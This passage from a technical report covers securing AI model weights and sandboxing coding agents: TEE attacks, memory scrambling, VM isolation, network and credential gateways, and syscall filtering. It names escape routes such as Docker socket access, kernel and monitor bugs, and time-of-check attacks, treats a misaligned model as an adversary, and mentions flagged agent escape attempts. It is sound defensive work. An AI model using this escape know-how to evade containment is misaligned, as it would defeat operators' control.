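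This lets an attacker learn which ciphertext stands for which value. If a program repeatedly writes one of a few possible values to a particular address while it uses a secret key, the attacker can match each ciphertext to its value and then read the values as the program runs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers extracted signing keys this way from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on an AMD machine with Ciphertext Hiding on. Ciphertext Hiding keeps the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, but a device on the memory bus can still read it.

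The weights are a poor target for this method. The loader writes them to host memory once, and each 16-byte block of ciphertext contains 16 different weights, so the attacker sees few repetitions to learn from. The attestation key is a much more useful target. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that TEE.fail can extract the complete key that certifies an Intel TDX machine. With that key, an attacker could sign a statement that a machine is running the approved loader when it is running something else. The key server would then send the decryption key to the attacker. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying the attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because that relies on the confidential virtual machine.

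The attacker might not need to enter the data centre. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can buy one, extract its key at home and use it to request the weights' decryption key. The company can prevent this by accepting only particular machines and keeping the key server off the public internet. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running a machine endorse it, and notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack. These measures help against outsiders but do much less against the cloud company's own technicians, who work inside the guarded building on machines their employer has endorsed.

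AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no planned mitigations, because AMD doesn't count physical attacks among the threats that SEV-SNP should stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position and listed the Xeon 6 among the affected processors. A full fix would require a new encryption engine in the processor. The researchers suggested software countermeasures in the meantime, though these would probably add a lot of overhead. There was no evidence that criminals had used the attack when the researchers published it in October 2025.

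NVIDIA's position on physical attacks is less clear. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection from interposers on PCIe and DDR memory among the goals of NVIDIA's confidential mode. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks from the protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that RAND's recommendation for stopping state hackers calls for TEEs that protect against physical attacks, so current Intel and AMD processors don't meet it.

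The 2026 attack on AMD is worrying because it needs no interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how researchers exploited a flaw in the way EPYC Milan processors decrypt firmware to run their own code on the security processor that manages confidential virtual machines. They then bypassed the access controls on the chip's fuses and read the secret seed behind its attestation keys. AMD normally gives a processor a new attestation key when its firmware changes, so that customers can tell whether it has the latest fixes. Someone who knows the seed should be able to calculate the new keys too, so a firmware update can't restore trust in that chip. The safest response is for the key server to reject Milan processors. The attack doesn't show that AMD's newer generations have the same flaws.

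### Scrambling the copy that stays in GPU memory

Confidential computing leaves readable weights in HBM, where an attacker who bypasses the access checks could copy them. CloakLM, the software that Jain and colleagues built, tries to make that copy useless by scrambling its layout. It needs no special hardware and works in three tiers:

- The first tier fills idle time on the PCIe connection with harmless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy GPU memory over it.
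- The second loads the model's layers in random order, so that their addresses no longer reveal which layer comes first.
- The third scatters each block of weights over random 2 MB pages of GPU memory and can rearrange them while the model runs.

The GPU's page tables record where each page is stored, so the inference server can use the model as usual. An attacker with only the raw memory finds the pages in the wrong order.

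Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on L40S GPUs. Without CloakLM, more than 90% of the weights' address ranges were on neighbouring physical pages. CloakLM reduced this to less than 3%. They then tried to rebuild a model by copying the GPU's memory and reordering its segments until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time. A 64 MB piece takes up 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

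Inference speed didn't measurably change. Rearranging the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and had a negligible effect when the server did it about every 1,000 steps. The extra PCIe traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. At that rate, a thief could still copy 125 GB from each of the example's GPUs in about 21 minutes, which is probably too fast for people to respond. The traffic also added 9 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds to that of the 30-billion-parameter model.

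Jain and colleagues' tests were limited. They didn't have the equipment to record real PCIe traffic, so they emulated that attack in software. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen model's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing, but the model was a small image classifier with two possible answers. Their attack on GPU memory tried page orders blindly. A better attacker might use statistical patterns to work out which pages belong together, and wouldn't have to guess the whole order at once.

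Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They want rebuilding the model to cost more than training a new one, and they expect determined attackers to get around the scrambling eventually. They also trust the host's operating system and hypervisor, so CloakLM alone doesn't protect the example model from the cloud company, which could read the page tables and put the pages back in order. A confidential virtual machine would hide the software that sets up those tables, and CloakLM would scramble the weights that the GPU leaves readable. Combining them makes sense, but nobody seems to have tested it.

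### Confining the software inside a TEE

A TEE doesn't confine the software running inside it. An attacker who exploited the vLLM parser bug inside a confidential virtual machine could still send the weights out, and the hardware would hide the attack from the cloud company's security staff.

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways for software in a confidential virtual machine to leak data. The guest's kernel can read a program's memory or turn private pages into shared ones so that a device can copy them. The program itself can write the data to a disk or send it over the network. It can also hide data in the details of its requests, for example by making many system calls to signal a one and few to signal a zero.

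Their system, Erebor, closes all three by adding a sandbox inside the confidential virtual machine. A small monitor takes over the most sensitive parts of the guest's kernel, including its page tables and its channel to the hypervisor. The rest of the kernel can change these only through the monitor, which blocks any change that would let outside software read the sandbox's working memory. The monitor also hides the processor's registers whenever an interrupt takes control from the sandbox.

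The program in the sandbox can't make system calls or hypercalls. It gets files, threads and memory from a *library operating system*, a set of operating-system functions that runs inside the sandbox. A customer's data arrives through an encrypted connection that ends at the monitor, and the results leave the same way. Sandboxes can share large read-only data, such as a model's weights, and this sharing reduced memory use by up to 89% compared with simpler designs.

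Erebor slowed realistic programs, including language model inference, by 4.5% to 13.2% compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. It needs no changes to the cloud provider's hypervisor, which makes it easier to adopt than designs that rely on AMD's privilege levels for confidential virtual machines.

Zhang and colleagues designed Erebor to protect customers' data from a dishonest service, but the same sandbox could keep a hijacked inference server from sending out weights. Erebor supports only programs that run on the CPU, so it would first have to be extended to GPUs. A GPU server constantly exchanges data with its GPUs through a large driver, which the monitor would also have to control. An attacker could still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies, so the company would still have to limit outbound data. Erebor also doesn't address leaks through timing or shared processor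 hardware.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, divide up the TEE differently. They point out that all code in a confidential virtual machine normally has the same privilege, so one compromised agent can reach everything else there. If each agent gets its own machine, each machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server supports only about 500. Their system, Omega, puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses AMD's privilege levels to separate them from the monitor that enforces the rules. In their tests, it matched the speed of unprotected deployments. But Omega also runs the model's server in that machine, so a flaw in the shared monitor could expose the weights to an agent's code. The example service avoids this risk by using separate machines.

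*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent, the model and outside applications in separate confidential virtual machines on one device. It uses Arm's new confidential computing design, which relies on about 27,000 lines of trusted firmware instead of a hypervisor of about 300,000 lines. The slowdown stayed below 5.15% on a prototype built on a small, inexpensive board, used because no commercial chip with Arm's design was available.

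### A dedicated module for weights

Even a well-designed TEE on a GPU server depends on dozens of components. Gekker and colleagues propose replacing them with a *secure weight module*, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the calculations that use them. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or driver. Other computers could send it an input and receive an output, but the hardware would have no command for reading a weight.

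Banks and cloud companies already use a similar device, the *hardware security module*, to protect cryptographic keys. The weight module would be far harder to build, because a key is a few dozen bytes and needs a fairly simple chip, while a large language model needs something close to a full GPU.

Gekker and colleagues outline a chip that can perform only the operations that inference requires. It would keep the weights in a write-once store and put inputs, intermediate results and outputs in separate memory. Fixed connections between the two would let the chip compute with the weights without copying them out. These limits should block the identity-matrix trick, which makes an ordinary GPU copy its weights by multiplying them by an identity matrix. A separate monitor on the chip would raise an alarm if the processor did anything unexpected. The enclosure would detect physical tampering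 and erase its secrets.

Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that a chip this simple keeps the weights inside. Such a proof isn't realistic for an ordinary GPU, which has billions of transistors and a large software stack.

The restrictions would make the module less useful in other ways. Engineers often diagnose problems by inspecting a model's internal values, and the module would have to report errors without revealing those values. Researchers couldn't use it for work that needs access to the weights. If a new model needed an operation that the chip didn't support, the company might have to buy new hardware. The manufacturer would need a way to fix the firmware without letting attackers in or breaking attestation, and somebody would have to decide who controls the keys. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module should slow inference by less than 10%. They expect the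 accelerator's design to be a bigger obstacle to that than the security features.

Nobody has built such a module. Leading firms estimate that developing protection against tampering by the most capable states would take 18 months to four years, and Gekker and colleagues estimate that the complete module is several years from production.

It also wouldn't stop *distillation*, which is training another model to imitate the first one's answers. The module has to answer questions to be useful, and every answer reveals a little about the model. The operator could return less information with each token, hide the model's reasoning, add noise or look for suspicious patterns of questions. Each makes copying harder, but most also make the service worse for honest customers, and researchers haven't found a way to guarantee that the answers don't reveal too much.

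## Choosing the boundary around code an agent runs

On the coding agent's machines, the company has to protect the host and its other customers from the commands that the model writes.

An agent working for a customer may install a package that contains an attacker's program. To read a file or open a network connection, the program has to send a request to code outside the sandbox, and a bug in that code may let the program escape. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much outside code the program can send requests to, and in what the attacker can reach by exploiting a bug in it.

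Engineers usually rank sandboxes by reasoning about this exposed code, because there is little direct evidence. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

### Sandboxes that share the host's kernel

In an *operating-system sandbox*, the agent's commands are ordinary programs on the host, and the host's kernel restricts them. Linux has several tools for this:

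- *Namespaces* give a program its own view of the machine, with separate lists of files, processes and network connections.
- *Seccomp* filters system calls by their number and simple arguments. It can block the call that mounts a disk, but it can't check which file a program opens, because the filename is in memory that the filter doesn't read.
- *Landlock* lets a program permanently give up access to files and network ports before it starts anything untrusted.
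- *Bubblewrap* is a small program that uses namespaces to start a command with only chosen directories visible.

GitLab runs its coding agents in a sandbox of this kind, made by Anthropic. An agent can write to its working directory and to `/tmp`, and can contact only approved domains. It can't read the directory that normally holds SSH keys. But GitLab lists no rules about other reads, so a password stored elsewhere on the machine might still be readable.

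An operating-system sandbox starts about as quickly as an ordinary program and needs almost no extra memory. But the agent's code can still make any system call to the host's kernel that the filter allows, so one exploitable kernel bug exposes everything on the machine.

A *container* combines namespaces, limits on processor time and memory, and a packaged set of files, so that each agent seems to have its own machine. The container still shares the host's kernel. Augment Code quotes the developers of gVisor, a competing kind of sandbox, as warning that code in a standard container is "only one system call away from host compromise".

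That warning is about attackers who have a kernel bug, but the software that sets up containers can also fail. Rashidi describes Leaky Vessels, a 2024 flaw in the widely used container runtime runc. Runc accidentally gave containers an open reference to a host directory, which a specially prepared container could use to reach the host's files. Runc's developers have fixed the flaw, but any sandbox built on a container runtime can have similar flaws.

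### A second kernel in user space

Google's *gVisor* runs between the agent's code and the host's kernel. When the agent's code tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it with its own code. It calls the host's kernel only when necessary, and uses a much smaller set of system calls. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* explains that gVisor reimplements most of Linux's system calls and needs no special privileges on the host.

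An attacker therefore usually needs two bugs, one that gives control of the gVisor process and another in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor can still call.

Every system call takes a longer path under gVisor, so the slowdown depends on how often a program makes them. A program that mostly does arithmetic runs at nearly full speed, but installing a package with thousands of small files takes noticeably longer. Some programs fail because they need a system call that gVisor doesn't support. gVisor doesn't need the processor's virtualisation features, so it works inside an ordinary rented virtual machine. AWS Labs uses it this way for agents on Amazon's Kubernetes service.

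### What happens when a guest leaves its virtual machine

A virtual machine gives the agent's code its own complete kernel. On Linux, a part of the host's kernel called KVM controls the processor's virtualisation features. A separate program, the *virtual machine monitor*, provides the guest's disk, network card and other devices. The monitor QEMU can imitate a whole PC. Firecracker, a monitor Amazon built for its Lambda service, runs *microVMs*, which have very few devices.

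Most of the guest's instructions run directly on the processor. When the guest does something that the hypervisor has to handle, the processor stops it and switches to the hypervisor, which engineers call a *VM exit*. Here is what happens when the agent's code saves a file:

1. The code makes a system call to the guest's kernel.
2. The guest's kernel writes a disk request into memory that the monitor can also read. The request contains the address and length of the data and its position on the disk.
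3. The guest's kernel writes to a device register to announce the request. This causes an exit, and the processor saves the guest's state, records the reason and starts running KVM.
4. KVM notifies the monitor.
5. The monitor checks that the address is inside the guest's memory and copies the data into a file on the host.
6. The monitor marks the request as finished and sends the guest an interrupt.

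An attacker who controls the guest's kernel controls everything in that request. Coding agents often have administrator rights inside their virtual machines so that they can install software, which means the company shouldn't count the guest's kernel as an obstacle. If the monitor used a false length in step 5 without checking it, it could write past the end of one of its own buffers, and the attacker might take over the monitor.

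Exits that involve only the processor and memory are of a few kinds and have simple formats. Devices need much more code, because each one has to interpret the guest's requests and keep state between them. According to Browserbase, a classic QEMU machine emulates a BIOS, a PCI bus, an IDE disk controller, a VGA graphics card and a PS/2 keyboard. In 2015 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike found a bug in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller that could let a guest take over the monitor, although few of the affected customers probably needed a floppy drive. Firecracker has only six devices, which Northflank lists as a network card, a disk, a device for returning spare memory, a direct channel to the host, a serial console and a minimal keyboard controller.

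Shared folders add another program on the host, which opens files on the guest's behalf. A guest can create a link inside the shared folder that points to a file outside it, and the program has to detect such links. It also has to make sure the guest doesn't replace a harmless file with a link after the program checks it but before the program opens it.

A networking helper reads the guest's packets and makes the corresponding connections from the host. It has to parse whatever the guest sends, and it has the host's network access. Even without a bug, a loose setting may let the guest reach services meant only for the host.

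A bug in a device doesn't necessarily give the attacker the whole host, because the monitor is an ordinary process and the host's kernel can restrict it. Firecracker comes with a launcher that puts each monitor in its own operating-system sandbox, so the attacker would need a second bug to escape. A bug in KVM is worse, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

### The options compared

The figures for containers and full virtual machines below come from Browserbase, and those for Firecracker from web-9ja's *Agent Sandboxing*. They are round numbers and don't come from a single test, so small differences between them mean little.

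| Option | Code between agent and host | What one bug exposes | Start-up and extra memory | What slows down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Host's kernel | The whole host | Almost none | Very little |
| Container | Host's kernel and container runtime | The whole host | 50 ms, 5 MiB | Very little |
| gVisor | gVisor, then part of the host's kernel | A restricted process | More than a container | System calls, opening files |
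| Firecracker microVM | KVM and six devices | A restricted process, or the host if the bug is in KVM | 125 ms, under 5 MiB | Disk and network requests |
| Full virtual machine | KVM and many devices | The same, if the operator restricts the monitor | Over 5 s, over 300 MiB | Disk and network requests |
| Dedicated machine | Network and management hardware | Other machines that accept its connections | Minutes, a whole computer | Nothing |

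A full virtual machine uses more resources than a microVM but doesn't isolate better, because its extra devices expose more code to attack. It makes sense when the agent needs Windows or unusual hardware.

A dedicated machine removes the shared kernel and hypervisor. But an attacker who controls it may be able to change its firmware, and that change could survive reinstalling the operating system, so the company has to check the firmware before giving the machine to another customer.

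A microVM's 125-millisecond delay is small in practice, about the time the example model takes to write eight tokens. Web-9ja also reports that one host can start 150 microVMs per second, so 1,000 sessions could start in about seven seconds. Their monitors would use about 5 GB of memory in total, compared with more than 300 GB for full virtual machines. The agents' own programs and kernels also need memory, and for a coding agent they usually need more than the monitor does.

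### Giving a sandbox a GPU

Most coding tasks don't need a GPU. E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents, offers them only with CPUs and points out that code inside a sandbox can still call a model provider over the internet. But an agent that tests GPU programs or trains small models does need a GPU.

In a container, the agent's programs use the GPU through the driver in the host's kernel. This driver is large, and it adds to the code an attacker can send requests to. The Rowhammer attack by Lin and colleagues took control of a host through a driver of this kind.

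The alternative is *passthrough*, which assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental version that uses VFIO, a Linux feature for assigning devices. The host's driver releases the GPU, and software in the sandbox operates it directly. A bug in the NVIDIA driver then exposes the guest's kernel instead of the host's, which is an improvement over a container.

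Compared with a microVM that has no GPU, though, passthrough exposes much more:

- The guest can tell the GPU to read or write any address, so only the IOMMU protects the host's memory.
- The monitor needs extra code to present a PCIe device to the guest and deliver its interrupts.
- The GPU has its own firmware and memory, which remain when the virtual machine is gone. The host has to clear them before the next customer arrives.
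- The GPU may access the guest's memory at any time, so the host can't reclaim the parts that seem idle and fits fewer sandboxes on each machine.

Firecracker leaves out GPU passthrough to keep its exposed code small, according to Northflank. The sandboxes from E2B, Fly.io and Vercel all use Firecracker, so none of them can offer GPUs. Northflank has an interest in saying this because it sells a competing service based on Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs each container or group of containers in a virtual machine. The project's *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes support for passthrough with and without confidential computing.

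In Docker's version, nothing else can be using the GPU. The example service should also keep the agent's GPU out of the servers that hold the weights and off their NVLink fabric.

Some agents need to work on model weights, and a narrow interface can replace direct access to them. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether models could repair or build neural networks by editing their weights. The agents ran without a GPU in an operating-system sandbox and could see only the task's files and their working directory. They could contact only the service running their own model and a local service that performed a limited number of operations on the neural network being edited.

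The test system flagged 39 of 312 runs for possible rule-breaking, which included both forbidden training methods and attempts to escape. Nobody had reviewed the flagged runs, so the number of real violations is unknown. The design also gave agents weights that weren't secret. For the example model, the local service would have to return measurements without returning the weights, and that interface is much harder to build.

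### Sandboxes from cloud providers in 2026

Until recently, running microVMs on rented machines was awkward. A rented machine is usually a virtual machine already, and Northflank notes that most of these don't make KVM available inside them. A company that wanted microVMs had to find a machine type that offered KVM, rent a whole physical server or buy a ready-made sandbox service.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) changed this with Nitro Sandboxes, which it launched on November 9, 2026, according to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026). AWS says they give each container the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine at close to normal speed. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) explains that the sandbox takes its processors and memory from the customer's rented machine but runs beside it, under the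 same hypervisor. This avoids running one virtual machine inside another.

Nitro also moves much of the exposed code to other hardware. Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, told Techstrong TV that the hypervisor on the main processors only divides up processors and memory. Separate computers in the same enclosure provide the virtual disks and networks. An attacker who exploited a bug in a virtual disk would get into one of those computers, away from the processors that run other customers' code but possibly still close to their data.

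AWS has also worked on a mathematical proof that the hypervisor isolates its guests correctly, as Saidi describes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of bugs in the code it covers, but it can't fix mistakes in a customer's network rules.

Customers choose between two modes with one line of configuration. `isolated-sandbox` protects the host from the code inside. `confidential-sandbox` also protects the code from whoever administers the host, and can use attestation before releasing keys. `isolated-sandbox` is enough for the example's agents unless customers want to hide their files from the company that runs the service.

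According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), the main restrictions are that a sandbox can't have a GPU and that customers can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor. A machine with 64 virtual processors could therefore hold up to 320. On processors that run two threads per core, customers also get only half the computing power. AWS may be leaving one thread idle because programs on the same core can leak data to each other.

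AWS offers a second option for companies that don't want to manage machines. It announced Lambda MicroVMs, which use Firecracker and keep their memory and files between commands, in *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*. According to AWS's guide to running Claude agents on them, they take from under a second to several seconds to start from a saved snapshot, and a session can last up to eight hours. InfoQ (2026) describes a test in which a small web application was suspended and then resumed where it had stopped.

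Google offers both gVisor and microVMs for its Kubernetes service. According to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*, customers can select microVMs only through the command line or an API, because the web console doesn't offer them. InfoQ classifies Cloudflare's sandboxes as container-based. A product called a "container" may or may not have its own kernel, so customers should test whether it does.

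### Matching the boundary to the adversary

The company should assume that someone will eventually escape the sandbox, and ask what that person could then access. The boundary's required strength depends on that access and on who might control the agent's code.

| Who might control the code | What an escape would reach | Suitable boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, but the code may be faulty | One developer's own files | Operating-system sandbox |
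| A hijacker | One customer's session | gVisor, or a container in its own virtual machine |
| A hijacker | Many customers' sessions | A microVM for each session |
| A state's hackers or a misaligned model | A route to the weights or their keys | A dedicated machine, with a microVM on it |

Limiting what an escape would reach can help as much as a stronger sandbox. A KVM bug that exposes all 200 customers on a shared host would expose only one if each host served one customer at a time. Dedicated hosts leave some capacity idle, so a company may want to reserve them for customers with sensitive code.

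When two options seem equally suitable, the stronger one is probably right for a public service. AI models have made bugs easier to find, as Calif's six-day attack on macOS suggests, and 125 milliseconds is a short delay for keeping the host's kernel out of the code's direct reach. Some products let the operator choose separately for each type of agent. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes one, still in preview, that offers microVMs by default and ordinary containers where the risk is low.

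No boundary controls what an agent does with the access it is supposed to have. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases, and a sandbox would normally allow all of them. A practical precaution is to save the state of the customer's files before each command so that they can be restored. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, which can save or restore a sandbox in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed.

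### Setting up the example agent's sandbox

Suppose a customer asks the example service's agent to fix a failing test. Many customers share each host, so the company runs every session in its own microVM, on machines that hold neither the weights nor any keys to them. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists five layers of protection for a similar sandbox on a developer's computer, covering the hypervisor, the network, the Docker Engine, the working files and credentials. The settings below address the same five areas and also limit the sandbox's resources and lifetime.

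| Setting | Value | Check | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Its own | Read `/proc/sys/kernel/random/boot_id` inside and on the host | Different values |
| Files | A copy of the repository on a temporary disk, with no host folders | Run `findmnt`, then search for a marker file left on the host | No shared folders and no marker |
| Control sockets | None that lead to the host | Start a test container on the host, then run `docker ps` inside | An error, or a list without the test container |
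| Credentials | A placeholder | Run `env`, then use the placeholder from another machine | No real key, and the request fails |
| Outbound destinations | Code host and package registry | Use `curl` on the registry, an unlisted site and an unlisted address | Only the registry answers |
| Resources | 2 processors, 4 GB of memory, 20 GB of disk, 1 hour | Run `nproc`, `free -m` and `df -h`, then start a program that never ends | Matching sizes, and the host stops the machine after an hour |
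| Destruction | Delete the machine and its disk | Leave a marker file, end the session and search for it in a new one | No marker |

The harness should run the quick checks before it sends the model's first command, and refuse to continue if one fails. Otherwise the agent may run without a sandbox, as can happen in GitLab when a job lacks permission to create namespaces. The only sign is a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, administrators have been able to make such jobs fail instead. GitLab cautions that this can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image, because GitLab only looks for the sandbox program and the project decides which program that is.

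A check should also test the protection itself. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* suggests a command that prints the type of isolation each sandbox is configured to use. This catches a missing setting, but not a host that doesn't apply it. Edera, which sells isolation software, has its users verify that each sandbox really has its own kernel. The boot ID in the table can be used for the same check, because Linux creates a new one each time a kernel starts, and containers on one host all see the same value.

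**Files.** Copying the repository into the microVM avoids the need for a shared-folder program on the host. When the agent finishes, the service copies out a list of changes for the customer to review. It shouldn't copy back the whole directory, because a repository can contain scripts that other tools run automatically. Rashidi describes a flaw that let early versions of Claude Code run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. A hijacked agent could plant code that runs in this way when the customer opens the folder.

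Docker's control socket accepts commands for the Docker daemon, which normally runs as root. An agent that can reach the host's socket can start a container with the host's entire disk mounted, so it can escape without exploiting a bug. If the agent has to build containers, it should have its own Docker Engine inside the microVM.

**Credentials.** The agent needs to fetch code from the customer's private repository without holding the customer's key. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes adding credentials at the network layer, after a request has left the sandbox. In AWS's open-source Strands Box, the agent holds a placeholder, and a gateway replaces it with the real key in outgoing requests, according to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026).

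The setup in AWS's guide for Lambda MicroVMs offers less protection. It keeps the customer's main Anthropic key off AWS's machines, but lets code in the microVM read another key that belongs to the agent's environment. Commands that the model writes may be able to read that key too, unless something inside the microVM isolates them from that code.

A gateway keeps an attacker from stealing the key, but a hijacked agent can still use it until the session ends. The key should therefore work only for this repository. Strands Box can add conditions, such as allowing `git push` only after the tests pass. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's companion post on the design, acknowledges that the interpreters and gateways that enforce these rules add complex code to the trusted computing base, where a bug could let an agent bypass the rules.

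The company should block all outbound destinations and then allow only those the task needs. Listing dangerous commands to block works badly. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 such lists from public projects, which found that 69.0% to 98.6% were easy to bypass, depending on the method. For example, a rule against `rm` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file.

Even a short list of permitted sites can allow too much. GitLab warns that an agent that takes over an allowed service can also use that service's connections. An allowed code host may let the agent upload the customer's files to an attacker's repository on the same site, so the gateway should check which repository each request is for. GitLab's sandbox always allows connections to `host.docker.internal`, a name that usually refers to the host machine, so administrators should check which services are listening on it.

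The unlisted addresses in the test should include the cloud's metadata service, where a rented machine can request its own credentials. The test should also try the one connection that should succeed, because a broken network would pass a test that only checks for blocked connections.

The network rules have to run outside the microVM, where the agent's administrator rights don't apply. AWS Labs blocks unapproved destinations both when a program looks up a domain name and when it sends packets. Spectro Cloud plans to enforce the rules on a separate NVIDIA network processor, so they would still apply to an agent that escaped onto the host. This would be a useful second boundary, as long as the host can't change the processor's settings.

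**Resources.** A microVM has a fixed amount of memory and disk, so a runaway program inside it can't use up the host's. The host has to enforce the time limit, because the agent could stop a timer inside the guest. The host should also cap the total data that leaves the sandbox, since someone who hijacks the agent can copy files out through an allowed site.

**Destruction.** A hijacker who changes a system file keeps control for as long as the machine exists. Cloudflare's sandboxes sleep when idle, and a request with the same name wakes the same sandbox. This is convenient for a long project but gives the hijacker another chance every time the customer returns. AWS terminates a Lambda MicroVM when its session ends. The example service should do the same and start each new session from a snapshot taken before any agent code ran. MicroVMs started from the same snapshot begin with the same random-number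 state, so each needs fresh randomness before it creates any keys.

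## Restricting and signing privileged calls

A program that only does arithmetic in its own memory can do little damage. It has to make a privileged call to read a file, send data or start another program, so engineers can prevent a lot of harm by checking those calls. In the example service, the kernel on the GPU server receives calls from vLLM, the host's kernel receives calls from each microVM's monitor, and a gateway receives the agent's requests to the customer's code host.

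### Allowing fewer system calls

Linux 6.0.8 offers 64-bit x86 programs 361 system calls. *SysXCHG* (Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis, 2023) cites an analysis of about 30,000 Debian programs in which the median program needed 90. Blocking the calls a program doesn't need keeps an attacker from exploiting any bugs in them and limits what a hijacked program can do.

Seccomp, the filter that containers use, runs a small program in the kernel at every system call. The program reads the call's number, the processor architecture and the values in the argument registers. Its result determines whether the kernel allows the call, returns an error, logs it or ends the process. The program has to check the architecture as well as the number, because a processor that supports two calling conventions may use one number for two different calls.

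A filter works best on a program with one job, such as a microVM's monitor. A coding agent's shell is much harder to filter, because it starts compilers, package managers and test suites. These programs inherit the shell's filter and can't loosen it, so the filter must allow every call that any of them might need. Gaidis and colleagues found that, as a result, some programs could make up to 114% more calls than they needed.

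One system puts a filter inside each program file, signs the file, and has the kernel swap filters when one program replaces another. It slowed the real-world programs tested by at most 1.71%. But the kernel refuses to open a program without a valid signature, so an agent couldn't run something it had just compiled. It could still run a Python script, though only under the Python interpreter's filter, which has to suit every Python program.

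### Checking arguments that can't change

Suppose a supervisor program lets the agent's code open only files in the customer's repository. The system call to open a file contains only the memory address of the file's name. One thread in the agent's code makes a call to open `repo/test.py`, and the supervisor reads the name and approves the call. Before the kernel reads the name, a second thread replaces it with the path of a password file, which the kernel then opens. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* attack.

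Seccomp filters avoid the problem only because they can't read file names. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* accordingly describes filtering as a tool for people who build sandboxes, not a sandbox in itself.

When a program asks to open a file, a filter can pass the call to a supervisor to inspect. The supervisor should copy the file name into its own memory, check the copy, open the file, and pass the open file to the program. If the supervisor only approved the original call, the kernel would read the name again from the program's memory, where the program could have changed it after the check.

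Like a shared-folder program, the supervisor must also check for links that lead outside the repository. In *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, the file-handling code keeps every path inside a fixed directory and does not follow links.

### Authenticated system calls

A filter applies to a whole program, so an attacker who takes over the program can make any call the filter allows from anywhere in the program's code. *Authenticated System Calls* (Rajagopalan, Hiltunen and colleagues, 2005) tied each call to the place in the program that makes it.

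An administrator first runs a trusted installer on the program. The installer disassembles the machine code, finds every system call, and works out which arguments are always the same. From this it writes a policy for each call. One of the paper's examples is a call to `fcntl`, which changes the settings of an open file. Its policy allows `fcntl` from address 0x806c57b if parameter 1, the command, equals 2. Parameter 0, which identifies the file, can have any value.

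The installer encodes this policy as a string of bytes:

| Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `005c` | The number of the `fcntl` call |
| `00000011` | The call's address and parameter 1 are fixed, and parameter 0 is free |
| `0806c57b` | The address of the call |
| `00000002` | The required value of parameter 1 |

The installer then computes a 128-bit *message authentication code* (MAC) from the string and a secret key. Only someone with the key can compute the right MAC for a given string. The installer stores the MAC in the program's data and adds two arguments to the call: the second row of the table and a pointer to the MAC. The installer and the kernel have the key, but the program never does.

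When the program makes the call, the kernel does the following:

1. It finds the address that the call came from, using the return address.
2. It builds the byte string again from the call's actual number, address and fixed arguments.
3. It computes the MAC of that string with its own copy of the key.
4. It compares the result with the MAC that the program supplied.
5. If they match, it carries out the call. If not, it ends the program, logs the call and alerts the administrator.

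If an attacker changes parameter 1 from 2 to 4, the kernel builds a different string and gets a different MAC, so the call fails. The same happens if the attacker copies the call to another address or edits the second row to make parameter 1 free. A call with no MAC also fails. But the attacker can jump to the original `fcntl` call and choose any open file, because the policy leaves parameter 0 free.

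Each call includes its own policy, so the kernel doesn't have to store policies. The prototype added just over 200 lines to the part of Linux that receives system calls, plus a cryptographic library of about 3,000 lines.

### How much the codes cover and what they cost

Bison, a tool that generates parsers, makes system calls from 158 places in its code, with 321 arguments in total. The installer could authenticate 90 of them, or 28%. Another 31 only specify where the kernel should write its results, and 69 are file descriptors, the numbers that identify open files. A program receives these while it runs, so the installer can't determine them in advance. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggested having the kernel check that each descriptor came from the right earlier call, but they hadn't built this.

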